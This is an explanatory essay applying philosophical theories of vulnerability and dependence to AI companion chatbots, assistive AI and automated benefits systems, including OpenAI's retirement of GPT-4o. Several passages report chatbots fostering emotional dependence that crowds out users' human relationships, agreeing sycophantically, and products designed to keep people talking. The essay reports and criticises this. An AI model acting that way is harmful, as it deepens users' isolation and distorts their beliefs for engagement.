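Suppose a retired bus driver moves to a new town to be near his daughter, who then takes a job abroad. He joins a choir and phones his sister on Sundays, but most evenings he is alone. The local council gives him a companion chatbot to relieve his loneliness.

His need for company is an inherent source of vulnerability, while the move and his daughter's departure are situational sources. His vulnerability to loneliness is dispositional when he first arrives and occurrent by the time the council steps in.

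At first the chatbot helps, because it is always free to talk and remembers the names of his old colleagues. But it is easier company than the choir, so he begins to skip rehearsals, and then he stops phoning his sister. A year later he has less human contact than before and relies on a product that its maker could alter or withdraw. The council's remedy has produced what Mackenzie, Rogers and Dodds call pathogenic vulnerability, because it has deepened his original vulnerability and added a new one, which will stay dispositional until the company alters or withdraws the product.

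The harm comes from what the man's conversations with the chatbot replaced, so neither "error" nor "bias" describes it well. An engineer could read a year of the conversations and find every reply accurate and kind. An auditor who compared how the chatbot treats men and women, or old and young people, might find no difference. To detect a pathogenic effect, someone has to compare the man's life with the chatbot to the life he would probably have had without it. That means asking about the choir and the sister, who may not appear in the chatbot's logs.

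The comparison can be difficult. Perhaps he stopped singing because of a bad knee and would have been even lonelier without the chatbot. Or perhaps he never much liked the choir and was glad of an excuse to leave. If he understands what he is giving up and could easily go back, it is less clear that anything pathogenic has happened, because he is still in control of his life.

The label also leaves open how much the council is to blame. Rogers says that pathogenic vulnerability basically arises from unjust circumstances, but she also includes policies that unintentionally make people worse off. A council that chose the chatbot carefully may have done nothing unjust. It should still help put things right, but it doesn't deserve the blame that a company would deserve for designing the chatbot to keep him at home.

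Taking the chatbot away overnight could backfire again by leaving him with neither the chatbot nor human company. To put things right, the council would do better to ask him what he misses. If he wants to sing again, the council could arrange a lift to rehearsals, and the chatbot company could let him set the chatbot to stay silent on choir nights.

### The four people

The 15-year-old's need for friends is inherent, and his reliance on a companion that a company controls is situational. He is content, so his vulnerability to losing the companion is probably dispositional, which means there is still time to reduce it. For example, the company could promise to notify him of any changes. If the companion is crowding out his friends, as happened with the bus driver, the vulnerability is pathogenic too. His parents would also create a pathogenic vulnerability if they deleted the app and he had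 nobody else to confide in.

The surgeon's capacity for grief is an inherent source of vulnerability, her husband's death is a situational one, and her vulnerability is occurrent. She therefore counts as vulnerable under the taxonomy, though she would not under a list of vulnerable groups. Because grief already makes people feel powerless, the chatbot should be slow to decide for her that she should stop talking and sleep. It can't restore her control over what has happened, but it could ask what would help and mention that she might call a friend in the morning.

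In this taxonomy, the lawyer's blindness is an inherent source of vulnerability, but his inability to check a misread clause is mostly situational, because searchable contracts would remove much of it even though he would still be blind. If the assistant simplified his documents to protect him, it would create a pathogenic vulnerability, because he would know less about his own cases and might not realise it.

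The woman on benefits is dispositionally vulnerable even when the amount is right, because she depends on a system she can't inspect. If the amount is wrong and she falls behind with the rent, her vulnerability becomes occurrent. It is also pathogenic, since the payment exists to keep her out of hardship. If the agency followed the rule Rogers suggests for disasters, it would give priority to people its own system had harmed. An official would then have a reason to reopen her case before that of someone equally poor whom the system had paid correctly. But the agency would first have to find out that it had harmed her, which is another reason for regular checks.

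## Vulnerability as layers that can be added and removed

Mackenzie, Rogers and Dodds sort vulnerabilities by where they come from. Florencia Luna thinks it is more useful to look at how they work in a particular person's life. In 2009 she proposed thinking of vulnerability as layers instead of using "vulnerable" as a label for groups. In 2019 she added a procedure for deciding which layers matter most.

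A layer is one source of a person's vulnerability in a given context. *Opportunities and Challenges of Operating Semi-Autonomous Vehicles* (Mukherjee, Kumar and Cabrera, 2026) retells Luna's example of a woman with an unwanted pregnancy. If her country has made abortion a crime, she has a legal layer of vulnerability, and probably social and medical ones too. Changing the law would remove the legal layer, and money or education might protect her even if the law stayed the same. She would be a "pregnant woman" in every case, so that label alone doesn't show how vulnerable she is. On this view, everyone has some layers, but some people have more of them, or worse ones, and should get more protection.

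### Luna's procedure

Palk, Bitta and colleagues (2020), in *Investigating assumptions of vulnerability*, explain the procedure for research ethics committees. It comes to roughly five steps:

1. Identify the layers that the person has in this context.
2. For each layer, find the stimulus condition, which is the event that would turn the vulnerability into actual harm.
3. Check for cascade layers, which create new layers or make existing ones worse.
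4. Rank the layers by how likely they are to cause harm and how bad the harm would be.
5. Remove the layers that can go and reduce the others, taking care not to make any of them worse.

Tran, Duwal and colleagues (2026), in *Exploring layers of vulnerability during COVID-19*, used Luna's ideas to analyse interviews with 93 people in Indonesia, Nepal and Vietnam. One interviewee, whom they call Sheela, sold goods from a cart in Nepal and kept her kidney disease under control with regular hospital visits. When the government imposed a lockdown and transport stopped, she missed three months of check-ups, and fluid built up in her body until she needed urgent treatment. Her illness was a layer of vulnerability that predated the pandemic, and the lockdown was its stimulus condition.

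The case of May, a restaurant worker in Vietnam, shows how a cascade works. She was in her twenties, healthy and in a steady job, so nobody would have classed her as vulnerable. When she caught COVID-19, the authorities isolated her in a hospital, and people who feared the disease turned against her. Her landlady evicted her while she was still in hospital, and she lost her job when she came back. Even after finding new work and a new flat, she was afraid to tell anyone that she had been ill. The stigma was a cascade layer because it created further layers of vulnerability, one economic and one psychological.

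The same stimulus condition doesn't harm everyone. Thanh, who ran a company with hundreds of employees, went to the same hospital with the same disease. He expected rumours, so he started a blog about his travels and his health, and his neighbours celebrated when he came home. Tran and colleagues call resources like his protective factors.

They had begun by asking 16 officials, hospital leaders and community leaders who was vulnerable. Most of the answers were groups of people, such as health workers, wage workers and people with other illnesses. Stigma, which did May so much damage, was missing from these answers.

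Cascade layers usually belong near the top of the ranking, as an invented example shows. Suppose a tenant has a 30% chance of catching flu this winter, a harm scored as 10, and a 10% chance of losing her job, scored as 20. Multiplying probability by harm gives 3 for flu and 2 for the job loss, so flu looks more urgent. But if losing her job would bring a 50% chance of eviction, scored as 80, the expected harm of losing it is 20 plus half of 80, or 60. Ten per cent of that is 6, so the job loss should come first.

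The last step can go wrong if a committee removes the danger by excluding the person from the study. Palk and colleagues discuss psychiatric inpatients, whom researchers sometimes leave out of genetic studies that outpatients may join, because it is harder to get committees to approve including them. The usual worry is that inpatients can't give valid consent, but many people with schizophrenia do as well on tests of decision-making capacity as people without it. An inpatient who takes her medicine and has a safe place to sleep may be more capable than an outpatient who has neither. A committee that trusts such a test for outpatients has little reason not to offer it to inpatients. Exclusion also adds a layer of vulnerability, as it did for pregnant women, because researchers who never study inpatients may take longer to find treatments for the most severe forms of an illness.

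### Whether layers need a taxonomy

Luna's *Rubens, Corsets and Taxonomies* (2015) replies to Margaret Meek Lange, Rogers and Dodds, who had accepted much of her criticism of labels but wanted to classify the layers by source. They hoped to show that "distinct sources generate distinct obligations". Luna objects that we don't need a taxonomy to analyse layers, that theirs is inadequate, and that they fail to connect its categories to specific duties.

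Rogers and her colleagues have a good answer to the first complaint. Someone identifying layers needs some idea of where to look, or they may find only what they already expected, as the officials in Tran's study did. Palk and colleagues tell committees to use various definitions and taxonomies at this step, and they sort the inpatients' layers into those related to consent, exploitation and justice. They also warn that a committee relying only on a taxonomy may start to treat it as a checklist. Luna could accept a taxonomy as a source of prompts and object only to stopping there, which would leave little disagreement.

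Rogers admits that the categories overlap. This would be a serious problem if the category alone decided the response, but it matters less if the category is one clue among several. The term "pathogenic" also describes how a vulnerability arose, whereas a cascade layer is any layer that leads to others, however it began. In an example from Palk and colleagues, a student with an undiagnosed psychiatric disorder fails her courses, leaves university, gets worse and becomes isolated. She may have avoided doctors because people around her stigmatise mental illness, or the disorder may have gone unnoticed for a more innocent reason. The cascade is the same in both cases, but the vulnerability would be pathogenic only in the first.

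Luna's complaint about duties is the strongest, since knowing whether a vulnerability is inherent or situational doesn't settle most of what anyone should do about it. But Rogers and her colleagues can point to cases where the source does matter. Imagine two tenants who are equally likely to be evicted and would suffer equally. One lost her job when her employer went bankrupt, while the other is in arrears because the council lost her payments. A ranking by probability and harm would rate them equally, but the council owes the second tenant a correction and probably an apology, and we can see this only by asking how she became vulnerable.

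### From layers to situations

In *Situating Vulnerability*, Hanhui Xu and colleagues adapt Luna's idea of layers to chatbots that remember their users, sympathise with them and talk as if they cared. These chatbots have to answer in seconds, whereas ethics committees can take weeks over a study. Xu and colleagues reject the two usual ways of making such chatbots safer.

One approach is to restrict everyone, by refusing sensitive topics or making replies less warm. This would remove benefits, because companion chatbots have supported isolated people and, in some documented cases, eased suicidal thoughts among students who had nobody else to talk to. It also overlooks that the harm usually happens over many conversations. A chatbot that coolly offers options can do the same damage as one that says "I understand, and I am here" if both are available without limit. Xu and colleagues add that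 users who want warmth will look for it in less regulated products, which is plausible, though they give little evidence of how many would switch.

The other way is to sort users into groups and apply stricter rules to some of them, for example by keeping older people or minors off companion chatbots. Xu and colleagues call this using the group as a gate. They ask what such a system should do with a user who is 78, lives alone, has heart failure and is grieving for a spouse. There may be one rule for older people, another for the chronically ill and a third for the isolated. If the system applies the strictest rule, the people with the most problems face the most restrictions. If it applies the first rule that matches, the user's protection depends on the order of the list. A longer list wouldn't fix this, and it would still miss someone who was fine in January but was diagnosed with an illness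 or divorced by March. Tang, Simko and Zou (2025) similarly argue that studying one vulnerable population of technology users at a time can hide differences within it and reinforce stereotypes.

Xu and colleagues want chatbots to respond to "vulnerability situations" instead. A situation combines the user's condition, the subject of the conversation, the pattern that the relationship is falling into, and the design of the product, such as whether it has a memory and whether its maker gains by keeping people talking. They describe five:

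- In a physical situation, the user's body or life is in danger, or a long illness or disability is a constant strain. In an emergency the chatbot should break off and tell the user plainly to get help. Otherwise it should offer practical support and not treat every conversation as a crisis.
- In an emotional situation, the user is struggling to manage strong feelings, so a slightly wrong reply can do unusual damage. The chatbot should acknowledge the feeling before giving advice, and it should not supply endless reassurance.
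- In a cognitive situation, the conversation could distort what the user believes, often because the chatbot agrees too readily. It should put accuracy before agreement.
- In an autonomy situation, another person or the chatbot itself is taking over the user's decisions. The chatbot should keep the alternatives in view and help the user reason.
- In a relational situation, the user has become so attached that their mood depends on how the chatbot responds. It should avoid endearments and gently encourage contact with other people.

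The 78-year-old could be in the physical, emotional and relational situations at once. Xu and colleagues would have the chatbot meet the requirements of all three, starting with the most urgent. Suppose she mentions that she has slept in a chair since the funeral because she can't breathe lying down. Breathlessness when lying flat is a common sign that heart failure is getting worse, so the chatbot should first tell her to get medical help straight away. A chatbot following a rule for bereaved users might only console her about the empty bed. If she had only complained that low-salt soup is dull, nothing would be urgent, and the chatbot could respond to the complaint itself.

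### Groups as priors

Groups still have a role in this framework, which Xu and colleagues summarise as "groups indicate where to look; situations determine what to do." They treat group membership as a prior, a starting assumption that raises the level of protection before the user has said anything revealing. Membership can also strengthen the chatbot's response once it has recognised a situation, so that a referral it would only suggest to most users becomes mandatory.

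A second invented example shows how a prior differs from a gate. Suppose companion chatbots crowd out the friends of 10% of the 15-year-olds who use them and 2% of the adults, and that affected users are five times as likely as other users to say that nobody else understands them. If a user says this, the probability that the chatbot is crowding out their friends rises to about 36% for a 15-year-old and 9% for an adult. With a prior, the remark is evidence of harm for both users but justifies a stronger response to the 15-year-old. A gate would restrict the 15-year-old before she said anything and do nothing for the adult, whatever she said.

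Xu and colleagues concede that the main risk to minors may leave no cue in the conversation. They worry that thousands of ordinary, pleasant exchanges will teach children what to expect from a relationship before they can question it. The chatbot's only sign of this risk would then be the child's age.

This concession is important because if children at risk talk just like other children, nothing they say can change the initial estimate, and every child gets extra protection because of age alone. That is very close to what Xu and colleagues mean by a gate. A defender of the prior could reply that a gate would shut children out of companion chatbots, whereas a prior might only make the companion plainer and less intimate. The prior would then be less strict, but it would still be a rule about a group, which may be right for young children.

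It is also unclear what Xu and colleagues want the chatbot to retain. They want each assessment to expire with the situation, so that nobody is permanently labelled "fragile" in a company's records, and they want users to be able to dispute it. But they also say that growing attachment shows up only across many conversations, so a chatbot that discarded its assessments might never detect it. The chatbot could perhaps keep the conversations and discard only the assessments, but then it would have to reanalyze months of conversations to reach them again.

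### Drivers of partly automated cars

Road safety experts use the term "vulnerable road users" for people outside a vehicle, such as pedestrians and cyclists. Mukherjee and colleagues argue that the driver can be vulnerable too when the car partly drives itself, because the driver remains responsible for a system that they can't fully understand or control. They interviewed 17 people who had spent at least six months using Tesla's Full Self-Driving, which steers, brakes and accelerates but requires constant supervision by the driver.

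The interviews suggested three layers of vulnerability. The psychological layer concerns trust and attention. One driver admitted falling asleep for a few seconds on the highway. The operational layer is the work of supervising the car. Another driver said the car would take a familiar junction the same way 98 times out of 100 and then do something different. The social layer covers training and responsibility. Several drivers had learned to use the system from YouTube or relatives.

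Mukherjee and colleagues think drivers are most vulnerable when these layers combine. Trusting the car is fairly safe while it behaves predictably. But if a software update changes how it drives and nobody explains the change, the same trust can make the driver slower to react.

Each layer could also protect people. Trust kept some drivers calm when they had to take over, and other owners' videos warned them about difficult junctions. This does not quite fit Luna's account, in which a layer makes a person more vulnerable. "Psychological", "operational" and "social" seem to be headings for factors that can help or harm, so they form a small taxonomy, as do Xu's five situations. Rogers and her colleagues could fairly point out that people who start with Luna's layers keep needing categories to organise them.

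Mukherjee and colleagues recruited most of their drivers through direct outreach, online groups and referrals, and nearly all of the drivers used the system for at least 90% of their driving. The drivers' accounts help us understand what supervising the car is like, but not how much any layer raises the risk of a crash. Mukherjee and colleagues also don't rank the layers, so a regulator could not use the study to decide whether to start with training, software updates or advertising.

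### Judging harm at the scale of a chatbot

Ranking the layers turns Luna's description of someone's life into advice, but it requires judgments about how bad each harm would be, which the layers don't include. In the tenant example, somebody had to decide that eviction is eight times as bad as flu. Two people could agree on every layer and every probability and still disagree about what to do first because they judge the harms differently.

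Tran and colleagues describe the real case of Yuliana, a farmer in Indonesia who had to hold a ceremony 40 days after her father-in-law's death. Custom required her to serve betel nuts, which guests chew and spit out, but this went against COVID-19 rules. If she didn't serve them, her neighbours might take offence and refuse her family respect and support in future. She served them. A health official would probably have ranked infection above social standing, and the idea of a layer doesn't show which of them was right. Looking for cascades does narrow the disagreement, because the official might not have realised how much the family could lose along with its standing.

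Finding the layers also takes time. For *Layered vulnerability and researchers' responsibilities*, Kimani, Molyneux and colleagues (2024) spoke to 62 people over three phases to understand the lives of adolescents with HIV in one Kenyan study. They found that stigma at school and in clinics could lead young people to miss their medicine, which damaged their health and then their education. The most serious vulnerabilities were unrelated to taking part in the research, so a committee that looked only at the research would have missed them.

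No company could interview 62 people for every user. A chatbot has one advantage over a committee: it already processes every message, so it can assess each new one with little extra computation. But it lacks information from outside the conversation, such as whether the user has friends nearby or when the rent is due, and asking everyone about these things would be intrusive. Xu and colleagues would let the chatbot infer only what it needs for its response, which protects privacy but leaves many layers and stimulus conditions undetected. They also admit that their requirements exceed what current systems reliably deliver. Even rare errors in spotting cues add up over millions of conversations.

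A company could instead study the layers in common situations slowly, through interviews like Kimani's, and train its chatbot on what it learned. It would then rely on general categories again and lose some of the attention to individuals that makes layers attractive. But it could revise the categories as it learned more, and it would at least have asked the people concerned which harms they feared most.

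### Layers in the four cases

The 15-year-old relies on his companion chatbot, and the stimulus condition for this layer is any change the company makes to the chatbot. The company chooses when to make changes, so it can prevent the harm more easily than he or his parents can. His reliance may also be a cascade layer. If he has let his friendships lapse, losing the companion could leave him isolated, and his schoolwork might suffer next. Because he is content, he may never say anything to alert the chatbot, in which case Xu and colleagues would fall back on his age.

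The surgeon has layers of vulnerability at two in the morning that she may not have by lunchtime, when her friends are awake. Xu and colleagues would class this as an emotional situation, in which the chatbot should acknowledge her grief but avoid giving her hours of reassurance. If she mentions that she is operating at eight, the chatbot would have a good reason to bring up her lack of sleep, which could start a cascade that ends in harm to a patient. When she asks about a drug dose a month later, it should answer her as it would any other surgeon.

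The lawyer's main layer of vulnerability is that he can't quickly check what the assistant reads to him, and a misread clause would be its stimulus condition. Xu and colleagues list disability under physical situations, but his case fits better under cognitive situations, which they say include anyone whose only source on an important matter is the AI system. The assistant should therefore tell him when it is unsure of a word.

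For the woman on benefits, a wrong payment could start a cascade. She might fall behind with the rent, lose her home, miss letters sent to her old address and then lose the benefit. That risk gives an official a reason to look at her case before that of someone with the same income who lives rent-free with family. But she never talks to the system, so it can't pick up cues as a chatbot might, and Luna's procedure doesn't specify who should find out what layers she has.

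## Dependence as the source of special duties

Luna's procedure can show what might harm a person, but not who has to prevent it. In *Protecting the Vulnerable*, Goodin argues that this duty falls mainly on whoever the person depends on, whether or not they agreed to help. Depending on someone, in this sense, means needing them to do something, or not to do it, for one's interests to be met.

### Duties nobody agreed to

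Most of us think we owe more to our children, friends, clients and people we have made promises to than to strangers. The usual explanation is voluntarism, the view that we chose to take on these special responsibilities. Goodin thinks this misdescribes them. Parents have to feed even a baby they didn't plan. *Parental Responsibility*, a post on the same teaching blog as *The Vulnerability Principle*, explains that society decides who will look after a child, but the responsibility itself comes from the child's vulnerability.

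Promises look like a better case for voluntarism. Suppose a man promises to drive his neighbour to hospital on Monday, so she doesn't book a taxi. Goodin would say he mustn't let her down because she is now relying on him. But a voluntarist can reply that she relies on him, rather than another neighbour with a car, only because he promised. *Vulnerability vs. Voluntarism*, another post on the blog, suggests that vulnerability may explain why someone deserves protection, while something else, such as consent, explains why a particular person has to provide it. If so, Goodin hasn't found a single source for all special duties, though he can still be right that some arise without anyone's consent.

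Goodin also holds that these responsibilities "precede and constrain any bargain between the parties". A surgeon can't escape the duty to operate carefully by having the patient sign a form that permits carelessness. Similarly, a chatbot company can't settle what it owes its users just by writing terms of service that let it change the product whenever it likes.

Responsibility comes in degrees. Lotz (2017) explains in *Parental vulnerability* that Goodin thinks a person is more vulnerable to you the more control you have over what happens to them and the more they have at stake. This test doesn't include kinship or friendship, so a person can be vulnerable to a stranger. If a hiker breaks a leg on a remote path and only one walker comes by, the hiker depends on that walker for an hour or so about as much as a child depends on a parent. Goodin extends the same reasoning to foreign aid, future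 generations and the natural environment.

### When several people could help

*The Vulnerability Principle* gives the example of an airline passenger who stops breathing. The duty to help him falls more heavily on a nurse who knows how to resuscitate him than on a philosopher who doesn't. But if three people on the plane know how, each may wait for the others to act.

Goodin (1985), in *Vulnerabilities and Responsibilities*, accepts that people can be vulnerable to us collectively as well as individually. When they are, the group has to organise itself so that somebody acts. Passengers on a plane can do this in a few seconds, but feeding everyone who can't afford food takes an institution. Goodin therefore defends the welfare state as a way for citizens to fulfil a duty that none of them could fulfil alone.

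The members of a group needn't share the responsibility equally. Parents have the first duty to feed their child, and other people must step in if they don't. Dodds, in the 2014 collection *Vulnerability*, warns that giving parents the main responsibility also gives everyone else a reason not to intervene, which can leave a neglected child even more dependent on the people neglecting her.

### Power over what someone needs

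Goodin objects to relationships that make exploitation easy, but he doesn't want to abolish dependence. The danger is greatest when one side is much more powerful, the other needs something vital and can't get it elsewhere, and the powerful side can give or withhold it at will. Goodin calls this last feature discretionary control.

A farmer who owns the only well in a village can turn anyone away. Even if he never does, the villagers have to keep him happy. The village could end his monopoly by digging a second well, or remove his discretion by giving the villagers a legal right to water. Goodin would want it to do one or the other, because the villagers shouldn't have to rely on the farmer staying kind.

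In *Self-Reliance Versus the Welfare State*, Goodin (1985) used this argument against people who wanted to replace the welfare state with "self-reliance". He argues that self-reliance in practice means relying on one's family. A man can refuse to lend his sister money because he dislikes her boyfriend, but an official who administers a legal right to benefits need not have that kind of discretion. Many officials do have it, so the argument supports a welfare state with clear rules better than it supports welfare states in general.

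Some relationships of dependence are impossible to abolish. Lotz argues that young children largely meet Goodin's conditions for being exploitable by their parents, and adds that they neither chose the relationship nor can leave it. Nobody can make a toddler independent, but teachers, doctors and courts can give an older child other sources of help.

### Dependence as a normal part of life

The philosopher Alasdair MacIntyre, in *Dependent Rational Animals* (1999), treats dependence as a normal part of life, much as Fineman does, whereas Goodin's examples can make it sound like a misfortune. MacIntyre thinks moral philosophers have neglected dependence because they imagine that our ability to reason is separate from our animal bodies. He argues that people need "the virtues of acknowledged dependence" as well as those of independent reasoning.

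This is a useful warning against trying to remove every dependence. Formosa gives the related example of protecting yourself from disloyal friends by having no friends, which would lose you something worth much more than the safety. MacIntyre and Goodin can agree here, since a friend who might let you down doesn't have the kind of control over you that a farmer with the only well has.

In *Love's Labor* (1999), Eva Feder Kittay argues that society owes carers support because it couldn't exist without their work. Her daughter Sesha has severe intellectual disabilities, and Kittay says that no accommodation or law could make her self-supporting. Kittay criticises John Rawls's theory of justice, which starts from citizens who can cooperate fully throughout their lives and so has trouble accommodating both Sesha and the person who looks after her. Carers can become dependent themselves, which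 Kittay calls secondary dependency. A carer who gives up a job may have to depend on a partner or the state for money, and may have nobody to look after her if she falls ill.

Dodds reports that many children under 18 in Australia look after parents with mental illnesses. When she wrote, these children were too young to receive the benefits and services available to adult carers. The parents depended on their children for care, while the children depended on their parents legally and emotionally.

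Some of Kittay's critics share most of her aims. Dodds agrees that supporting carers is a matter of justice, but worries that thinking of people mainly as dependent makes it hard to say when caring for someone demands too much. *Private Dependence, Public Personhood* (2015) objects that Kittay leaves the relationship between carer and cared-for outside politics and brings society in only to support it. Both criticisms suggest that a carer and the person she looks after each need rights of their own, so that neither has to rely on the other's goodwill.

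### Objections to dependence-based duties

People can become dependent through injustice. Kittay considers a slave whose master relies on him. If duties simply followed dependence, the slave would owe the master care. Kittay answers that an unjust relationship can cancel the obligation, so we have to ask how the dependence arose. This amendment seems necessary. Goodin could reply that his theory already condemns slavery as exploitative, but that wouldn't settle what the slave owes the master while still enslaved. The amendment doesn't release a powerful party from its duties when that party created the dependence itself, such as a company that designed a chatbot to make people rely on it.

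The philosopher Margaret Urban Walker adds that societies create dependence by deciding who is responsible for whom. Children depend on their own parents, rather than on the whole village, partly because law and custom give parents the job. Parents must still feed their children, but the arrangement needs its own justification, and the dependence it creates can't provide one.

People also make themselves dependent. Formosa remarks that a person's risk of starving may be unjust if it comes from an unfair distribution of food, but not if he foolishly got lost in the desert. A driver who finds him should still give him water. His mistake might affect who pays for the petrol, but he still needs the water. Lasting dependence is harder to judge. Suppose a healthy man leaves his job because he expects his sister to support him. If that were enough to give her a duty, anyone could claim a relative's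 income by becoming needy. A defender of Goodin can answer that the man doesn't depend on her while he could go back to work. If he can't go back, that answer fails, and she may owe him help finding another way to live, though probably not an income for life.

Walker mainly objects that Goodin's principle is too broad. She distinguishes the millions of people we could in principle help from those who actually depend on us, such as our children. She argues that Goodin's most convincing examples involve people who already depend on someone in particular, so they don't show that we have similar duties to everyone we could help. In *Defending the Welfare State* (1986), an exchange with Goodin, Jeffrey Obler likewise challenged the idea that duties to needy strangers have the same source as duties to family.

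The best reply uses Goodin's degrees of control. If ten million taxpayers could each feed a hungry man, he depends very little on any one of them but completely on all of them together. So they should set up a scheme to feed him, and each owes a small share of the cost. This explains how a duty to strangers could be real without resembling a parent's duty to a child. It explains less well where the duty stops, because there may always be another person the taxpayers could help.

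Dependence can determine who must act without determining how strong a claim is. A nurse alone on a night ward may have two patients who can't get out of bed, one who can't reach his water and another who wants the radio on. Both depend on her entirely. She should bring the water first because thirst is worse than boredom, and that judgment concerns the patients' interests rather than their dependence. Goodin says his principle is above all an argument for helping people in dire need, but Mackenzie, Rogers and Dodds find that he explains too little about what counts as a need.

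A nurse has a special duty to bring her patient water because he is her patient. His thirst does not count for more than the same thirst in a patient on another ward. Her duty supports extra protection for him, but a hospital manager dividing money between wards has no reason to give the patient's interests extra weight.

### Who controls a chatbot

A chatbot's user may depend on several parties. A developer trains the model and decides when to retire it. A deployer, which may be the same company, builds a product on that model and sets the product's personality, memory and price. The deployer can also depend on the developer. Patel (2026), in *Are GPT-4o-mini and other models retiring from Azure Foundry as well*, asked on a Microsoft forum whether a model was about to be retired, because a product built on it would stop working.

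Philosophers disagree about whether an AI system could have duties, but Goodin's framework can be useful without an answer, since he allows the agent with control to be "actual or metaphorical". The system itself produces each reply, so it controls a good deal during a conversation. If a user mentions chest pain, it can urge her to call an ambulance before anyone at the company knows about it. But it does not control whether it will still be running next month. Developers can therefore train a system to respond well to people who rely on it, but they and the deployers must take responsibility for keeping it available.

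Whether users can be exploited also depends on whether they can leave. A student who wants an equation explained can switch to another chatbot in a minute, but someone with a companion chatbot may find it harder. *Negotiating Relationships with ChatGPT* (2026) found that some users try to preserve a companion by writing instructions for its behaviour or moving it to another platform. Sixth Tone's *China’s Chatbot Users Are Grieving the Loss of Their AI Partners* (2026) describes a woman who had modelled a chatbot on her former boyfriend. When the company ended the feature, she moved her data to its sister app and paid for a new version on another platform, but neither felt the same.

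*当一家 AI 陪伴公司死去* (2026), an article in the Chinese technology outlet 爱范儿 about the closure of an AI companion company, explains that a saved conversation records what a character said, but not how it would answer next. That depends on the model, the memory system and the safety rules all continuing to work as before. So users can usually take their saved conversations with them and replace the service, but may be unable to replace the relationship.

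Goodin's conditions require a vital need, and it is less clear that a particular AI companion is one. Human company probably is, and most people can find it elsewhere. But a person who has let other friendships lapse can't revive them in a week, so for a while the companion may be the only company available. This gives the provider a reason to encourage users' other friendships from the start, even if users then spend less time with the product.

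### OpenAI's withdrawal of GPT-4o

In August 2025, OpenAI released GPT-5 and removed GPT-4o, an older model that many ChatGPT users liked for its warmth. Techzine's *OpenAI to kill off GPT-4o, along with other legacy models* reports that OpenAI reversed the decision within 24 hours, after requests from paying customers. According to ITPro's *OpenAI admits losing access to GPT-4o will feel frustrating for users*, its chief executive, Sam Altman, then promised plenty of notice before any future retirement. On 29 January 2026, OpenAI (2026) announced that it would retire GPT-4o from ChatGPT on 13 February, 15 days later.

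Some users had come to rely heavily on ChatGPT. Semafor's *Chatbot lovers foreshadow AI’s new normal* describes Abbey, a 45-year-old single mother who considered herself married to her ChatGPT companion. She was working with a therapist to cut their time together from 15 hours a day to eight.

The August change had already shown that such users could be hurt. *Chatbot attachment issues* (Boles, 2026) reports on a study in which Julian De Freitas of Harvard Business School and his colleagues analysed Reddit posts from the 30 days before and after the change. The share of negative posts about ChatGPT rose from 20% to 33%. Among posts that expressed the loss of an attachment, about 15% also mentioned mental health. People who post on Reddit about a chatbot are probably unusually attached to it, and using a word like "depressed" doesn't establish a diagnosis. Still, De Freitas warns that attachment,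 though it can be good for people, exposes them to whatever the company does next, which is the same danger Goodin's theory would identify.

OpenAI defended the retirement partly by saying that only 0.1% of users still chose GPT-4o each day. That figure matters to the cost of keeping the model, but it doesn't show how much those users depended on it. For every hundred million users, 0.1% is 100,000 people. These users had kept choosing the old model for months after newer ones arrived, so they were probably among the most attached.

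On Goodin's account, the duty is to protect people's interests. A company can sometimes do that by taking something away, so the account doesn't imply that OpenAI had to keep the model forever. GPT-5 was reportedly less sycophantic, so some users may have been better off with it even though they missed its predecessor. OpenAI had also added settings for warmth and enthusiasm to the newer models in response to complaints.

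But the more people rely on a product, the more care a company should take in withdrawing it. Fifteen days is ample notice for someone who used GPT-4o to draft emails, but very little for someone in Abbey's position. OpenAI continued to offer the model to software developers, so it could presumably have given the users who relied on it most more time. It should also have made clear that this time the decision was final. OpenAI had reversed itself once before, and *What Happens When an AI Companion “Dies”?*, a forum post about research from the MIT Media Lab, says that people who think a loss is reversible may get stuck trying to undo it.

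Kittay's concern for carers also applies when a company withdraws an AI companion. A user who relied on it may start calling a sister at midnight instead. The company should take the burden on her into account when it plans the withdrawal, for instance by giving users time to tell their families and telling them where else they can find support.

Some companies can't afford to withdraw a service gradually. Character.AI, which let people talk to invented characters, entered bankruptcy in October 2026 (Dupré, 2026, *Google-Tied AI Startup Once Valued at a Billion Dollars Declares Bankruptcy*). 爱范儿 put its losses at $8 million to $9 million a month and its users at about 12 million. If no buyer appeared, users would be able to export their data, but nobody had promised that their characters would survive.

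A company with no money can hardly be obliged to keep its servers running, but it could have set money aside while it still had some. Governments could require every companion provider to do so. This would be a collective arrangement of the kind Goodin recommends, and users would no longer have to rely on each company's foresight.

Governments can also cause users to lose their AI companions. In July 2026, new Chinese rules banned services that induce emotional dependence. Alibaba's Qwen ended its companion feature the same day. ByteDance's Doubao also stopped the conversations, but kept users' data for three months to let them move their characters to another app. Goodin would support action against exploitative dependence, but if the state thinks people have come to depend on these products, it has a reason to let them leave gradually.

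### Whom the four people depend on

Because the 15-year-old depends on his companion's provider, the provider owes him notice of changes and shouldn't use his attachment to sell him things. His parents have the broader responsibility for him, but they can't warn him about an update they haven't heard of. If the provider withdraws the companion, it should tell his parents early enough for them to help him.

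The surgeon depends on the chatbot much less, because she has friends and could wake one of them. But she has turned to the chatbot at two in the morning, so it should answer her with care. Her friends owe her more over the following months, and the provider has no special duty to become one of them.

The lawyer relies on his assistant to read accurately, and his client relies on him. MacIntyre would see nothing wrong with either kind of dependence. The developer should tell the lawyer before it replaces the model, so he can test the new one on a contract he already knows. The developer has less power over him if he can easily switch to another reader, so a common file format would help more than a promise to treat disabled customers kindly.

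The woman on benefits needs money that only the agency can give her. Goodin's theory applies especially clearly to her case. The agency must get the amount right even though she never agreed to deal with its AI system, and buying the system from a company doesn't transfer that duty. She should also have a legal right to the correct amount, so that she doesn't have to rely on an official's sympathy.

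## People affected by AI systems they do not use

A woman on benefits may depend on an agency that uses an AI system but never deal with the system herself. Loan applicants are often in the same position, as are people whose streets the police patrol based on a program's output, and an ex-boyfriend whom a user describes to a chatbot. They all lack protections that users have.

### How exposure without use works

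If a chatbot gives a bad answer, the user can give it a thumbs-down. Developers train chatbots partly on such ratings, so users influence how later versions behave. A loan applicant assessed by an AI system has no such way to rate it. Developers could consult people like her in other ways, but few seem to. In *Stakeholder Participation for Responsible AI Development* (2025), 32% of respondents said their system affected people who didn't use it, but only 11% had involved any of those people.

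Affected parties may not know that a system exists, which makes it hard for them to object to it. Pinsent Masons' *Dutch data protection watchdog shows power against use of unlawful algorithm* describes how a Dutch benefits agency secretly used cookies to track visitors to its websites. The agency fed the data to an algorithm the visitors had never heard of, which it used to look for fraud by people living abroad while claiming unemployment benefit.

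They also find it harder to leave. A loan applicant can try another bank, although it may buy its credit scores from the same company. Someone who needs a state benefit can usually apply to only one state. *From Incidents to Insights* (2025), an analysis of recorded AI incidents, counts pupils harmed at school as members of the public because they can't avoid going there.

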